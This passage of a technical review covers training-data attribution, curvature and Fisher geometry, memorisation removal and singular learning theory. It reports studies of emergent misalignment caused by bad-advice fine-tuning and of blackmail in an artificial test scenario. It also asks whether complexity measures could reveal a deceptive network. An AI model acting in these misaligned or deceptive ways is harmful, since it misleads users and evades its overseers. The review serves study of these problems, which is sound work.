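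Paulo and colleagues got a better result from EK-FAC on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard was better at telling the two apart, scoring 0.9998 to EK-FAC's 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But filtering with EK-FAC reduced misalignment slightly more, apparently because the bad examples it removed had more effect. EK-FAC may have done better here than for Rosser and Lee partly because of the way Paulo and colleagues contrasted aligned and misaligned answers, but the models and datasets also differed.

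It therefore makes sense to try a judge or a probe first when cleaning a mixed dataset. Influence functions have a clearer advantage when all the examples look bad and the aim is to find which matter most. Even then, most of the benefit seems to come from the gradients rather than the Fisher matrix.

### Has anyone found the cause?

There is good evidence that influence rankings beat chance for emergent misalignment. Removing the top-ranked examples can also reduce the behaviour substantially, provided that enough of the remaining data is harmless. Neither result shows that these examples cause the behaviour, and experiments on more ordinary fine-tuning data suggest that many behaviours are not caused by any small set of examples.

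Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 on 25,000 varied examples and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples generally reduced the behaviours no more than removing examples at random, whichever ranking method they used. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the phrase less common in the model's responses. Most of the behaviours also appeared in a model trained only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning data could bring out.

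Refusal of harmful requests was the main exception. Probes and judges found examples whose removal reduced refusal, and training on coding problems alone did not produce it. When Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked 25% of examples to the coding data, the model began to refuse. Removing and adding the data both changed the model's behaviour, which is much stronger evidence of a cause than a ranking alone. However, influence functions were not among the most effective methods for finding this data.

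Deleting training data can also fail to remove a behaviour even when the responses in that data contribute to it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data. The model often doubted that the year was 2026 when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did so much less with OLMo's original responses. In 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for only those prompts was enough to produce the confusion, and replacing only those responses with OLMo's removed it. Dropping the prompts had almost no effect, because the remaining Gemini responses were enough to teach the same behaviour. The team found a similar pattern for blackmail in an artificial test scenario, using 540 prompts that involved role-play.

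The DeepMind team concludes that methods based on removing a little data suit behaviours that depend on a few examples, but not behaviours that any large enough part of the data can produce. Emergent misalignment in the bad-advice experiment is of the second kind, since a random 5% of the examples was enough to produce it. Its cause is better described as the kind of data together with what the model had already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* similarly uses the base model's representations to study how the bad data generalise.

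## Does loss curvature distinguish memorisation from generalisation?

Some researchers use loss curvature to compare whole networks, expecting those with a flatter loss to do better on new data. The evidence for this is mixed. Others use it to compare directions within one network, expecting the weights that store memorised text to lie in directions of low curvature. The evidence for this is better, although a simpler method that ignores curvature sometimes works about as well.

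### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that training should aim for flat minima, where the loss hardly changes if the weights move slightly. Such weights need less precision, so the solution takes fewer bits to describe, and simpler solutions should generalise better. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) gives a geometric version of the argument. Small changes in the weights shift the boundary between classes. If the training examples stay on the correct side, the boundary probably lies well away from them, so similar new examples should also be classified correctly.

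Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that sharpness depends on how one writes the weights. Suppose a network computes f = w₁w₂x, its only training example has x = 1 and target 1, and the loss is ½(f − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit the example exactly and compute the same function. At any minimum, where w₁w₂ = 1, the Hessian has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²), and its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The largest eigenvalue is therefore 2 at (1, 1), 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and about a million at (1000, 0.001).

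In a network of ReLU units, multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but can make the minimum of the loss much sharper. Sharpness in this sense can't explain generalisation, because rescaling the weights can change it without changing how the network performs.

Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix doesn't solve the problem, because Fisher eigenvalues also depend on the coordinates. If f is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the two matrices are equal at these minima, so the largest Fisher eigenvalue is also 100.01.

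### Scale-invariant measures and sharpness-aware training

One reply is to scale the steps as well. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and co-authors introduced in 2021, changes each weight in proportion to its own size. The Fisher-Rao norm, which Liang and co-authors proposed in 2019, applies the Fisher matrix to the weights themselves. Its square is wᵀFw, which is (2w₁w₂)² in the example. (It is a property of one network, unlike the Fisher-Rao distance between two distributions.)

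| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest Fisher eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest eigenvalue after scaling by the weights | 2 | 2 |
| Squared Fisher-Rao norm | 4 | 4 |

These measures still depend on how confident the network's predictions are. Suppose a linear classifier gives the correct label log-odds of 5 on every example. Doubling its weights raises the log-odds to 10 without changing any of its decisions, but the squared Fisher-Rao norm falls from 0.166 to 0.0045. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) notes that adaptive sharpness has the same problem, and therefore measures it both with and without normalising the logits.

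Another response was to train for flatness directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), from 2021, minimises the highest loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights. In practice, the optimiser takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

Ordinary SAM is not invariant to rescaling either. With ρ = 0.05, the highest nearby loss in the two-weight example is about 0.003 at (1, 1) and 0.125 at (10, 0.1), so SAM favours (1, 1) even though the two networks behave identically. SAM may still improve results in practice, even if its objective doesn't explain why some networks generalise better than others.

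### Does sharpness predict performance on new data?

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on several collections of trained networks. Among 56 vision transformers with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of the image model CLIP, most of them fine-tuned with different settings, the sharper ones did better on unusual images such as sketches. Error rates on one test of unfamiliar sentences ranged from 45% to 95% across 50 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned with different random seeds, but sharpness barely predicted which copies would do well.

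Sharpness followed the learning rate more closely than it followed generalisation. Higher learning rates generally produced flatter networks. A high learning rate can help when training an image classifier from scratch, but in fine-tuning it can destroy useful features that the model learned earlier. Flatness can therefore accompany better or worse results, depending on the setting.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that common ways to improve generalisation often made networks sharper. These are their averages for ten ResNet-18 networks per method, trained to classify small photographs:

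| Training method | Test accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 0.032 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 |
| Randomly rotated and cropped images | 88.6% | 3.94 |
| Both | 90.8% | 5.57 |

Some of this pattern probably comes from differences in how certain the networks are of their training labels. The plain networks classified essentially all their training images correctly, compared with about 98% for the networks trained with both methods. A network that is nearly certain of every training label has a small Fisher-Rao norm whether or not it generalises. The formula in this study strengthens this effect because it uses the labels in the data, as the empirical Fisher does. The results show that a flat minimum does not guarantee good generalisation, but they are weak evidence that sharpness itself helps.

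Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two rings of points. Moving the rings closer together led to sharper solutions, although every network still classified all the test points correctly. Training on random labels led to much sharper solutions than either. High sharpness can therefore come from memorising noise or from learning a fine but real distinction.

The most favourable recent evidence combines sharpness with a measure of complexity. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of networks in which one was both flatter and simpler than the other, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap between test loss and training loss. Uninformative measures would give a rate of about 50%. For one set of ResNet-18 networks, with the overall size of the weights as the measure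 of complexity, the rate was 49.5% when they measured sharpness by curvature at the minimum. It fell to 3.4% when they used the average rise in loss after large random changes to the weights, typically about half the size of each weight.

The Hessian and the Fisher matrix describe only small changes, so the measure that succeeded here is a different quantity. Curvature at the minimum still worked well when Cheng and colleagues measured complexity by the size of the network's logits, with an error rate of 4.1% across four pooled architectures, against 2.1% for the large random changes. But logit size may explain much of that result, because a wrong answer with large logits adds more to the test loss. For WideResNets without batch normalisation, every combination of measures was wrong in at least 27% of pairs.

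Curvature has a more direct connection to forgetting. If the gradient is near zero, a change d in the weights raises the loss by about ½ dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian, so a flatter model should lose less of its existing performance during further training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, by continuing its training for 50 billion tokens with either sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) or the standard method. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the SAM version's performance on general benchmarks dropped 31% less than the standard version's. After compression to four bits per weight, it dropped 40% less.

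SAM also reduced forgetting in smaller models that Watts and colleagues trained from scratch, even though their loss before fine-tuning was similar or slightly worse. Flatness can therefore help a model keep its abilities through fine-tuning without making it better beforehand.

### Why memorised examples can lie in flat directions

The loss on a single memorised example tends to be sharp. Reciting a long passage requires every token to be right, so a small change in the relevant weights can break the recitation. Image generators show a related pattern in curvature with respect to the input. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), models trained on 10,240 faces had higher curvature than models trained on as many varied photographs. The face models had memorised 23% or 40% of their training images, depending on the training method, while the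 other models had memorised almost none.

Merullo and colleagues argue that averaging over many examples reverses the relationship between memorisation and sharpness. Suppose a general skill gives one direction in weight space a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, so its average curvature is 1. Another direction is used only to recite one of those texts, and has a curvature of 100 on that text and 0 on the rest. Its average curvature is 0.1, which makes it ten times flatter than the first direction across the dataset, even though it is 100 times sharper on the recited text.

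The example also shows why low curvature is an imperfect sign of memorisation. A direction that few texts use will be flat on average, even if it performs a general calculation.

### Removing low-curvature weights from a language model

Merullo and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo-2 models, whose training data are public. For a weight matrix W, they used K-FAC's activation matrix A and gradient matrix S to compute

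C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

where v_j is an eigenvector of A and u_i is an eigenvector of S. They kept the pairs with the highest estimated curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, set the remaining coefficients C_ij to zero and rebuilt W. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they did this to two weight matrices in the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32 layers.

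To measure memorisation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it could recite and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next 48 exactly. Another test had the model complete the last eight tokens of famous quotations. The comparison methods were BalancedSubnet, which learns to switch off individual weights using examples of text to forget, and singular value decomposition (SVD), which removes the directions in which a weight matrix has the least effect on a typical vector. The table also gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

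| Edit to the 7B model | Exact recitation of training text | Exact recitation of quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The starting rates are near 100% because the researchers chose passages that the model had memorised. They also used known memorised passages to decide which layers to edit and how strongly. But K-FAC itself doesn't use a list of text to forget, and it suppressed the quotations much better than BalancedSubnet, which was trained on other passages. This is good evidence that different memorised texts rely on overlapping regions of the curvature spectrum.

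The edit has a noticeable cost. The rise in perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8 corresponds to about 0.18 nats of extra loss per token.

### What does the Fisher matrix add?

SVD uses no gradients or curvature, yet in the 7B model it suppressed recitation about as well as K-FAC, at a slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the weight matrix may respond most strongly along the main directions of its input activations, in which case its largest singular directions would resemble those that K-FAC keeps. They did not test this explanation directly. They tuned the two methods separately and edited different layers with each, so the comparison is between the best version of each method.

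K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where exact recitation of quotations fell to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for SVD at about the same perplexity. It also did better in an image classifier that had trained with random labels on 10% of its images:

| Edit to the image classifier | Repeats the memorised wrong label | Gives the true label instead | Accuracy on new images |
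|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

Both edits removed almost all of the memorised labels, but K-FAC preserved more of what the network had learned about images. In the language models, ranking directions by curvature also showed more clearly which ones process memorised text. At one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. The SVD ranking showed no such consistent pattern. However, the curvature measurement used only the eigenvectors of the activation matrix, and used the gradients only to rank them.

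Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* gives another reason not to assume that Fisher geometry is the best way to divide up a network. In this experiment at Goodfire, Mayner grouped small parts of a network's weights into mechanisms. Mayner chose Fisher similarity in advance as the main method, but grouping parts that mattered on the same inputs recovered the known mechanisms better.

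Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, computed each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, which removed approximation as a source of doubt. They trained small image classifiers on 50,000 photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only about 45 of the highest-curvature directions in the first layer, accuracy on photographs stayed near its maximum, but accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, no choice of directions separated accuracy on photographs from accuracy on noise images.

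The results were less clear when the network had to memorise wrong labels on 10% of the photographs. Bernstein and colleagues combined the Fisher matrices of all the layers, ignoring interactions between layers. When they computed these matrices from only the correctly labelled photographs, the high-curvature directions favoured the true labels. When they included the mislabelled photographs, this separation disappeared, although it remained in some individual layers. This limits the method's practical use, because someone cleaning up a real network usually doesn't know which examples are mislabelled.

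Mislabelled photographs also contributed to sharp and flat directions of the first layer in the same proportion as correctly labelled ones, whereas noise images contributed mainly to the flat ones. This is probably because a mislabelled photograph still has ordinary visual features, so the network processes it much like any other. The explanation based on rarely used directions therefore fits some kinds of memorisation better than others. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern could change in larger models.

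### Memory and reasoning

Merullo and colleagues ran the edited 7B model on a range of benchmarks and compared its scores with those of the original.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

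The edited model's errors in mathematics were often narrow. In one word problem, it correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It also lost more accuracy on facts that are rare in the training data than on common ones. Accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, but accuracy on questions about countries' largest cities barely changed.

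Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* relates these results to Andrej Karpathy's idea of a "cognitive core", a model that keeps its ability to reason but loses much of its stored knowledge. The edit damages recitation far more than performance on certain logic benchmarks, but this falls well short of separating memory from reasoning, partly because the edit leaves the attention weights and 29 of the 32 layers unchanged. Logical reasoning may survive because it depends mainly on the unedited parts, or because several parts of the model can do the same work.

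Some of the benchmark scores are also hard to interpret. The edited model scored 16.8% at tracking seven shuffled objects, up from 15.2% before the edit. Random guessing would score about 14%, so the original model had almost no ability at this task for the edit to damage.

The results also do not show that the model had memorised its arithmetic. It could instead add using a precise general procedure that relies on directions rarely used for other texts. Merullo and colleagues leave both explanations open.

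This uncertainty matters for methods that confine weight changes to directions of low curvature. *CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) use K-FAC to do this, so that a model can learn or forget something with less damage to its other abilities. *CurvDelta* reports better trade-offs than competing methods in mathematics, programming and unlearning. But a direction with low curvature on one sample of text may be essential for a rare skill, so the sample has to include text that exercises the abilities developers want to protect.

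### Privacy and copyright

Verbatim recitation raises privacy and copyright concerns. Goodfire cites Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a short prompt. The K-FAC edit could reduce accidental copying, including from texts that nobody has identified as memorised.

The edit does not guarantee that any particular text is gone. After it, the 7B model still reproduced 8.8% of the training passages and 23.8% of the quotations at least approximately. When the researchers shifted the starting point of the prompts, the average length of an exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Given the opening words of Harry Potter, the edited model added "London" to the address, then continued with the original sentence. Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring some memorised text back, and they don't claim to have removed it completely.

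Bernstein and colleagues say that keeping only the high-curvature directions can't make a network forget chosen examples, so a request to delete one person's data needs a more selective method. They also tried removing the sharpest directions for one example at a time. Removing nine directions for a single noise image cut accuracy on the full set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, so even this more targeted edit affected other memories. *AI Engram* (2026) targets specified material in a 1-billion-parameter language model and reports lower exact memorisation than with standard gradient-based unlearning.

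A model can also stop reciting a memorised text that is still detectable in its activations. In a small test in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an editing method called MEMIT made recall of nine memorised passages about 10,000 times less likely, but a probe trained on the model's activations could identify the memorised text as well as before. The K-FAC edit might do better or worse, because it selects directions by curvature and MEMIT doesn't, but low recitation rates alone don't show whether a model still holds private information.

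## Can geometry measure how complex a trained network is?

Two networks of the same size can reach the same loss with solutions of very different complexity. The number of weights doesn't distinguish them, and curvature at a minimum depends on how the weights are parameterized. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory instead measures the volume of weights near a solution that perform almost as well. The theory extends an older method for comparing statistical models.

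### Bayesian model comparison

The evidence for a model is the probability that it gives to the data, averaged over all its possible parameter values:

evidence = ∫ exp(−n L(w)) φ(w) dw

Here n is the number of data points, L(w) is the average loss with parameters w, and φ is the prior, a distribution over parameters chosen before seeing the data. Extra parameters can improve the best fit, but they also add many settings that fit badly, which lowers the average. For a large dataset and a model with d parameters, this trade-off gives the Bayesian information criterion of 1978:

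−log evidence ≈ n L(best w) + (d/2) log n

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 530 times in 1,000 tosses. A model with an adjustable bias fits 1.8 nats better than a model that assumes a fair coin, but the penalty for its one parameter is ½ log 1,000 ≈ 3.5 nats, so the fair-coin model scores better overall. With 560 heads, the adjustable model fits 7.2 nats better, which exceeds the penalty, so it scores better.

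The complexity penalty comes from the Fisher matrix F. Near the best parameters, a step s raises the loss by about ½ sᵀF s, so exp(−nL) is a bell curve whose width in each direction shrinks like 1/√n. With d directions, its volume shrinks like n^(−d/2), and the negative logarithm of this gives the penalty, (d/2) log n. If F has an eigenvalue of zero, the curve stays flat in that direction and the calculation fails. This is normal in large networks, which are singular models.

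### Replacing the parameter count with a volume

Watanabe's version works with volume directly. Let K(w) be the extra loss at w compared with the best weights w\*. The factor exp(−nK) is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it. The integral therefore roughly measures the volume of weights whose extra loss is below 1/n. Under fairly general conditions, the volume of weights with extra loss below a small ε follows

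V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient (the symbol is standard and has nothing to do with damping), and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Setting ε = 1/n and taking minus the logarithm gives the free-energy formula:

−log evidence ≈ n L(w\*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n

For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the older formula. If the integral covers only the neighbourhood of one solution, λ is the local learning coefficient. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes this coefficient as a number of bits. Halving the permitted extra loss divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying weights within the tighter limit takes λ more bits.

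### The loss a²b²

Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and the correct output is always zero apart from noise. Its loss beyond that caused by noise is proportional to a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The optimal weights therefore form a cross centred at a = b = 0.

Let both weights range from 0 to 1. The loss is below ε when ab is below √ε. If a is less than √ε, any b will do, which contributes an area of √ε. For a larger a, b must be below √ε/a, and adding up these strips gives √ε log(1/√ε). In total,

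V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

The power of ε is ½, so λ = ½, whereas a regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1. The logarithm means m = 2. With ε = 0.0001, about 5.6% of the square has a low enough loss, compared with 0.008% for the regular loss a² + b². With a million data points, the complexity terms come to 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 nats, compared with 13.8 for the regular model.

At the centre of the cross, every entry of the Fisher matrix F is zero, which shows that the (d/2) log n formula fails but not what should replace it. In a regular model, each direction with curvature contributes ½ to λ, so λ is half the rank of F. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) proves that this rule also holds wherever the rank of the network's response to weight changes is constant nearby. At a = 0, b = 1, for example,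 the rank is 1 and λ = ½. The rule fails at the centre, where the rank drops to 0 but λ is still ½.

The table gives more examples, mostly from Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

| Extra loss | Rank of F at a = b = 0 | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 2 | 1 |
| a² | 1 | ½ |
| a²b² | 0 | ½, with a logarithmic factor |
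| a⁴ + b⁴ | 0 | ½ |
| a²b⁴ | 0 | ¼ |

The last three losses have the same Fisher matrix F, but their coefficients λ differ because λ also depends on higher-order terms. For networks with one hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on λ equal to half the rank of F plus a contribution from those terms.

The coefficient λ does not depend on the choice of coordinates, so the rescaling objection to sharpness does not apply to it. In the two-weight example of that objection, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the second minimum is much sharper. λ also does not measure curvature, since 100a² and a² have the same coefficient.

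Exact values of the learning coefficient λ are hard to obtain. In principle, there are always coordinates that turn the loss into a product of powers, so that λ can be read from the exponents, but finding them is usually impractical. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) presents the first algorithm that is certain to finish for any polynomial in two variables, far fewer than the millions or billions of weights in a language model.

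### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Edmund Lau and co-authors devised the usual estimator for large networks. Like Bayesian influence functions, it takes noisy gradient steps around the trained weights w\*, aiming to draw weights with probability proportional to

exp( −nβ L(w) − ½γ × (squared distance from w\*) )

and the estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss over the samples. If low-loss weights are plentiful near w\*, the sampler finds them easily and the estimate is low. The researcher chooses β, which sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss, and γ, which sets how strongly a penalty pulls the samples back towards w\*.

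These choices matter a great deal. For a quadratic loss with Fisher eigenvalues e, perfect sampling would give

estimate = ½ Σ e / (e + γ/(nβ))

This is half the effective dimension that governs random projection, with damping γ/(nβ). In the earlier example with 10 eigenvalues of 1 and 4,990 of 0.001, the true coefficient is 2,500. The estimate is about 29 if γ/(nβ) is 0.1 and about 1,250 if it is 0.001. In practice the method counts directions sharper than a threshold that the researcher sets. The pull towards w\* also depends on the coordinates, so the estimate loses some of the true coefficient's invariance.

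*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about patterns in the training data. Under its assumptions, patterns that are too weak have almost no effect on the estimate, and β controls how strong a pattern must be to matter. This may be why estimates are often stable even when training hasn't reached a true minimum.

Sampling can also go wrong. Hoogland and colleagues show estimates that explode because the gradient term is too large, chains that don't settle because their steps are too small, and chains that escape to a better solution because the pull toward the trained weights is too weak. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that nothing guarantees convergence. In a language model with a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's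 predictions, so the samples no longer stayed near the trained model. Averaging only the last 60 draws rather than all of them typically made estimates 1.9 times as large, but barely changed the ranking of the model's components. Rankings from one fixed procedure are therefore more trustworthy than absolute values.

Some independent evidence suggests that the estimates reflect complexity. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compares them with how far one can compress the Pythia language models, for example by storing each weight less precisely. The two were closely related, in some cases linearly.

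### Stages of training

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Training steps | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
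| 900–6,500 | Uses position and learns common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads, which continue a sequence seen earlier in the text |

They found no significant change in a fifth stage. Repeated training runs divided into similar stages. The coefficient fell during the third stage while the model was building part of a new mechanism, so learning something new does not always make a network more complex by this measure.

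The researchers also trained a small transformer to do linear regression from examples in its input. The learning coefficient showed clear boundaries between stages, but Hessian statistics did not. This supports using the coefficient to detect that something has changed. The researchers needed tests designed for each behaviour to work out what had changed, and they don't claim that changes in the coefficient caused the changes in the model.

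### Grokking

Grokking is when a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. The training loss is already near zero by then, so it is little use for predicting the change. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. Their estimate of the coefficient, calculated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved.

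The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues followed almost the same path as the coefficient until the network generalised, then rose while the coefficient kept falling. The coefficient therefore provided information beyond the sum, but only after the transition one would want to detect.

The theory explains less of the plotted fall in the coefficient than it seems to. Cullen and colleagues derive a coefficient of at most 27,136 for memorising with 1,024 hidden units and a reference value of 80,896 for a typical generalising solution, which would imply a rise as the network moves from memorising to generalising. However, the two values aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. A trained network may also use fewer distinct hidden units than the reference value assumes.

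Final estimates of the coefficient rose in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width generalised. A higher coefficient in a wider network therefore does not show that the network learned a worse solution.

### Attention heads and other components

Varying only the weights in one part of a network gives a coefficient for that part. George Wang and co-authors used this method in 2025 to follow how attention heads specialise during training in small language models. Ji and colleagues ran a more demanding test in Pythia-1B. They first intervened on the model to identify which components match brackets, then measured the local geometry of all 144 components (attention heads and MLPs) at 154 points in training.

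In the final model, ranking components by their estimated coefficients gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, so the agreement may be specific to the artificial task.

Over time, changes in the sum of a component's Fisher eigenvalues had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing that component. The correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, with the effect of removing a typical component, so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. An estimate that counts sharp directions was more specific to each component. But this count doesn't increase when a direction already included gets sharper, and it hardly followed the bracket-matching components as their effects grew, with a correlation of 0.09.

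Ji and colleagues also measured how much information the coefficient added beyond the Fisher matrix. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the model's predictions, fourth-order terms typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%. Although the theory needs higher-order terms to define λ, the estimate at this distance depended almost entirely on the Fisher eigenvalues.

### Loss kernels

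The sampled weights contain more information than their average loss. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) records the loss on each input at every sampled set of weights, then calculates the covariance between the losses for each pair of inputs. If the losses on two inputs rise under the same weight changes, the network probably processes those inputs in similar ways. Bayesian influence functions use the same covariances to trace behaviour to training data.

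For a test with a known structure, Adam and colleagues trained a transformer on both addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for each task. Across 10,000 inputs, covariances were close to zero between inputs from different tasks and much larger between inputs from the same task. A map of the inputs based on these covariances had a cluster for each task, plus a small one for divisions with a numerator of zero.

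They then applied the method to 10,000 photographs and an image classifier. Animals separated from objects, and dogs, birds and insects occupied distinct regions. The untrained network showed no such structure. The categories matched an existing hierarchy of word meanings, which shows that the kernel finds sensible groups. The match is weaker evidence about mechanisms, because photographs of similar animals also share colours, textures and shapes.

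### Choosing data to shape a network

Wang and Murfet use the same kind of sampling to choose training data. Their main quantity, the susceptibility, estimates how the geometry of a solution or component would change if one piece of data had slightly more weight. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) finds that susceptibilities distinguish a model's components better when the samples favour low loss than when they are plain random noise.

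In one experiment, the 3-million-parameter language model was retrained with more or less weight on tokens linked to induction heads, with four models trained at each setting. Giving those tokens no weight almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. Giving them four times the usual weight made the heads form sooner and often produced three of them instead of the usual one or two.

In another experiment, which is closer to a safety problem, researchers trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, using data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule checks the nesting, and the other checks only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The researchers could tell which rule a network had learned by testing it on sequences such as "))((", which they had left out of training.

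They looked for training sequences that would raise one solution's learning coefficient more than the other's, then generated more of them. "Almost nested" sequences are valid apart from two extra closing brackets. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra brackets of one kind, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for most of their length. Both rules reject all of these sequences, so the new data gave no direct evidence of which rule was right. The team trained 100 networks on each dataset.

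| Training data | Mean accuracy on the left-out sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% |

After training with "almost nested" sequences, every network used the counting rule. As predicted, these sequences had raised the coefficient of the nesting solution and left that of the counting solution almost unchanged. The "almost equal" sequences were predicted to raise the coefficient of the counting solution, but they lowered both coefficients, especially that of the nesting solution. Behaviour changed in the intended direction, but one of the two predictions about geometry failed. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method based on small changes.

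### Could complexity reveal an unsafe network?

Measuring complexity might help with AI safety because tests can't always distinguish a network that follows its developers' intentions everywhere from one that does so only on inputs like those in the tests. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, observes that AI systems with the same input-output behaviour can still differ in how easy they are to understand. If the two networks also differ in complexity, the learning coefficient might distinguish them when the loss does not.

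The free-energy formula also predicts which of two solutions training will produce. If their losses are equal, the log-odds between them are approximately the difference in their coefficients times log n, where n is the number of data points. With a million data points, a difference of 10 favours the simpler solution by 138 nats, or odds of about 10^60 to 1.

That prediction applies to weights drawn from the Bayesian posterior, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet call the link between the two a hypothesis, and Cullen and colleagues say that a complete theory of it is still an open problem. One reason to doubt the link is that the posterior doesn't depend on the optimiser, but Shampoo and AdamW can reach different solutions from the same starting weights. Another is that in the bracket task, some networks trained on the original data learned one rule and some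 learned the other. If training sampled from the posterior, nearly all of them should have learned the simpler rule, unless the two coefficients were almost equal. The formula also describes what happens as the amount of data grows, whereas grokking happens on a fixed dataset as training continues.

Very different solutions can have the same coefficient, as a² and a⁴ + b⁴ do, so even a perfect estimate would not distinguish them. A simpler solution is also not always better. In the regression transformer that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the coefficient fell sharply late in training while the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. A deceptive network might be more complex than an honest one because it needs extra mechanisms, or simpler because it has learned a shortcut. The researchers could interpret the bracket networks because they already knew both rules and had test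 sequences that separated them.

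## Does Fisher geometry explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals?

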